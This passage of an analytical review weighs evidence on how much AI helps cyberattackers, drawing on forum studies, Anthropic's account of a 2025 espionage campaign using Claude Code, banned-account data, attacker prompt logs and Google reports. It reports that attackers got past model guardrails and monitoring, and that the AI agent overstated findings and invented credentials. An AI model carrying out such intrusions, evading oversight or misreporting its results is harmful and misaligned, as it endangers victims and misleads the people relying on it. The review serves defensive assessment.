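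The biggest gap is that no defenders fight back. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, gives some reason to think defenders would matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's network attack challenges but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, but such tests cost far more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

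## What records of real attackers show

To learn how much attackers gain from AI outside test networks, researchers have to study what attackers write to each other, what they ask AI models to do, and what they leave behind after an attack. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, reached the most skeptical conclusion from such material. It found no evidence that AI had caused major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

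### Discussions on underground forums

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language requests, with little attention to the code), and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between 1 November 2022 (ChatGPT was released that month) and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search terms included common words like "model" and "prompt".

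Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. The AI topics never contained more than 100 threads a month. This is probably an undercount, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

The main findings come from two researchers who read and analysed about 3,200 threads: 300 random ones, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI coding or hacking. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and its finer labels were almost always wrong. It labelled only 106 threads as cases of someone using AI to overcome a barrier, but that count is uninformative, and Hughes and colleagues don't rely on it.

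The forum users mostly applied AI to money-making schemes that already depended on automation. They mass-produced blogs to earn advertising revenue, ran social media bots, and wrote messages for romance scams. Returns were often low, and more competition pushed them lower. AI saved coding time for people who could already program, much as it does in ordinary software companies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using it to discover new vulnerabilities or meaningfully improve malware.

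Beginners gained little. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no guardrails, but few reported success with them. The apparent developers of one such product eventually described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

A second sample extends the study to 10 July 2026. From January, many forum users adopted Claude for coding, but still mainly for generic programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Users who discussed agents mostly used them for routine administration and bots.

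This update provides weaker evidence than the original. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which a language model had flagged. They warn that threads chosen this way give a misleading picture on their own, because the model finds only what researchers already know to ask for. The selection favours discussions of AI coding, so the continued lack of hacking success is informative. But the researchers could easily have missed a new use of agents that they had not thought to ask for.

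### Why ready-made tools leave less for AI to add

Hughes and colleagues explain these results with an economic argument. Since the 2000s, cybercrime has become a service industry. Some groups sell access to computers they have broken into, others rent out networks of infected machines, and customers with almost no technical skill buy what they need. Working scripts circulate cheaply or for free. A beginner who could use a chatbot to write mediocre malware can instead get tools that other criminals have already tested.

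Without AI, these criminals can still buy tools on a market, which is a much stronger baseline for measuring uplift than a search engine. A trial that allows its comparison group only web search could therefore overstate what AI adds for someone who would otherwise buy a tool. Coding also rarely limits a criminal business. Finding customers, moving money and avoiding detection are harder, and Hughes and colleagues saw more change where AI helped with such tasks, for example by making bots look less like bots.

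The argument is convincing for high-volume crime that relies on standard tools. It is weaker for a break-in to one particular well-defended network, since nobody sells a script for that. It also does not rule out indirect uplift, because if AI makes toolmakers more productive, their customers may get better or cheaper tools without using AI themselves. In the 2026 threads, many sellers of software services complained of falling prices, which is consistent with this.

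Another difficulty is that Hughes and colleagues infer a lack of success partly from silence. They argue that if AI worked well for hacking, people would be boasting about it, selling tools and sharing guides, as they have with earlier technology. This is reasonable for products aimed at beginners, because sellers need to advertise, but less so for a method that stays profitable only while few people know it. One forum user likewise said that the successful minority would never want to attract attention.

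The forums are also open to anyone, and the study doesn't cover states, organised crime groups or invitation-only communities. Some criminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord. The study is good evidence about ordinary forum users but weak evidence about the most capable attackers.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known evidence against the skeptical view involves the kind of attacker that the forum study leaves out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

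Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* reports that the company based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. The company also said that people supervised and stepped in at strategic points. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

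The percentages count actions, so they don't show how much working time the AI saved. An agent can carry out thousands of trivial steps while a person spends a day on one hard decision, and people also have to check the agent's false claims. If the percentages did measure working time, people would be doing only a tenth to a fifth of the work, and the same number of them could run five to ten times as many operations, which would be very large volume uplift. There is also no baseline. A state-backed group might have broken into the same targets without AI by using more staff.

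Several security researchers doubted the report. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The article also reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others recognise an attack and check a claim. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else does.

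Beaumont's objection seems the strongest, because without technical evidence outsiders can't check either the 80 to 90% figure or the number of successful intrusions. Tentler's objection is a reason to be surprised, but guardrails are inconsistent, and a determined group can try many approaches.

Anthropic gave more detail seven months later, although not as a direct reply to these critics. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) says the group connected Claude Code to existing open-source hacking tools. The AI explored networks, used stolen credentials to move between systems, and adapted when it met unexpected software. A person directed the final copying of data out of the network. The paper also says Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. This helps those partners but doesn't let independent researchers check the account.

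These details fit the skeptics' view that the operation involved few new hacking techniques. They also show why novelty is a poor test of uplift. The group used 30 kinds of technique, no more than some attackers whom Anthropic rated as low risk. It stood out because an agent linked the techniques together and carried them out with little help.

### A year of banned accounts

The campaign is one case in a larger dataset. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

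| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, known links to attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and use of interfaces that make automation easier |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential damage, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators |

The score combines many things besides uplift, and no part of it compares an attacker's results with and without AI. A skilled attacker with a valuable target could score highly while gaining very little from Claude. The rise from 33% to 56% means a larger share of the accounts Anthropic studied looked dangerous by its criteria, but it doesn't measure whether AI helped attackers more than before.

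With 832 accounts, so large a rise is very unlikely to be due to luck, but it could plausibly be due to a change in the sample. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so improved record-keeping could have changed the mix. Using a cut-off also makes the change look more dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

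Between the first and second halves of the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. This suggests a modest shift towards later stages of an attack. Most people still used AI to prepare attacks. Of the 832 people, 560 used it to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement.

Anthropic also argues that AI now performs technical work for people who lack the skill to do it. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. But these records mainly show what people asked Claude to do, so a novice who asked for help with 16 techniques may not have succeeded with any of them in a real attack.

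### Skill and guardrails in attackers' own logs

Programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs of the user's prompts on the user's machine. Analysts at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, collected logs that attackers had failed to protect. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices produced malicious software that worked to some degree but could do little to improve it, while advanced users built sophisticated tools.

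This matches the forum study's finding about who gains most, and it is evidence against the idea that AI makes everyone equally dangerous. But it doesn't show that novices get no uplift. A novice who could build nothing before and now has a crude working tool has gained something, even if an expert has gained more. Whether that gain matters depends on whether the novice could have bought a better tool instead.

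The two sources disagree about guardrails. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024 forum users struggled to find workarounds that lasted more than about a week, and concluded that guardrails were slowing the spread of AI among beginners. In the Talos logs, guardrails did little to stop attackers. Most got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks, and one switched to an uncensored model.

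Selection probably explains part of the difference. People who ask a forum for help are often stuck, whereas a long prompt log is more likely to come from someone who was finding the model useful. Guardrails may well discourage casual users and make large-scale misuse harder while barely slowing a persistent attacker.

### Faster attacks and worse ones

Google's 2026 reports describe increasing automation. In May, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit, and may have stopped the attacker before a planned large-scale attack. Hughes and colleagues found nothing like this on the forums.

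In September, Google described an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* presents the case as an example of AI giving smaller groups the reach of large ones. It attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE treats the attacker as separate from that group. If SecurityWeek is right, the case is weak evidence about how much AI helps novices, because TeamPCP had been running large attacks on open-source software since March.

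By 16 November, Google had written that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a server that investigators found exposed online, holding stolen data and an AI system. The system studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not installed them. Google did not say how many of these attacks had succeeded. It did say that some AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left recognisable traces.

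John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale." Speed alone can produce a lot of uplift, even without new techniques. If owners fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, 81% are still vulnerable after two days, but only about 12% after 20 days. An attacker whose exploit is ready in two days instead of 20 therefore has nearly seven times as many vulnerable machines to attack.

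Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, draws a more skeptical conclusion from similar attacks. In a conference talk reported in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Her examples included malware that did not work and a noisy, unreliable AI-written exploit for browser flaws. After adopting AI, a fraud group known for convincingly impersonating US government bodies began sending emails whose text did not match their subject lines, or that had no text.

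Of these records, the fraud group's case comes closest to measuring uplift, because Larson compares the same attacker before and after it started using AI. AI appears to have made each email worse. But Larson accepts that AI increases speed and scale, and the total effect depends on both the quality and the number of emails. If each email became 40% less effective and the group sent twice as many, it would still catch 20% more victims. Coker's account gives no figures for the change in effectiveness or volume.

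Proofpoint is also likely to see mostly bad examples of AI use, because analysts recognise AI-written material partly by its flaws, such as stray comments in code or websites that all look alike. When an attacker uses AI well, an analyst who has only the finished email or program may be unable to tell it from competent human work.

### Attackers who leave no record

AI companies, by contrast, can see the prompts, but only on their own services. An attacker who plans with Claude and writes code with another model will look less capable to Anthropic than they are. Attackers can avoid AI companies' monitoring altogether by running a downloaded model, and SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected China-linked group ran one inside cloud systems it had broken into.

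Some criminals steal access to paid AI services. According to Matthews, some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. This suggests that criminals value AI, but it is weak evidence of uplift, because stolen access costs thieves little and some resell it.

Successful attackers are also harder to study than unsuccessful ones, because Anthropic can analyse only the accounts it catches, and Talos only the logs that attackers leave exposed. This could bias the evidence in either direction. Careful attackers may escape notice, which would make AI misuse look less effective than it is. But companies investigate alarming cases more closely, which would make it look more effective.

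Publishers' interests may also affect what they report. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. A report of misuse is embarrassing for an AI company, but it also advertises a powerful model. Skeptics face similar pressures. A security company benefits if customers believe its existing products still work, and the forum study depends on the judgement of researchers who had already argued that cybercrime relies on ready-made tools.

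This is a reason to give more weight to evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make the reports false. The evidence from Hughes and colleagues is fairly easy to check, because other academics can get the forum data under licence. The exposed server Google reported is stronger evidence of real attacks than prompts alone, since it held data stolen from victims. To estimate uplift from it, researchers would also need to know how many victims there were and how many the same operator had before using AI.
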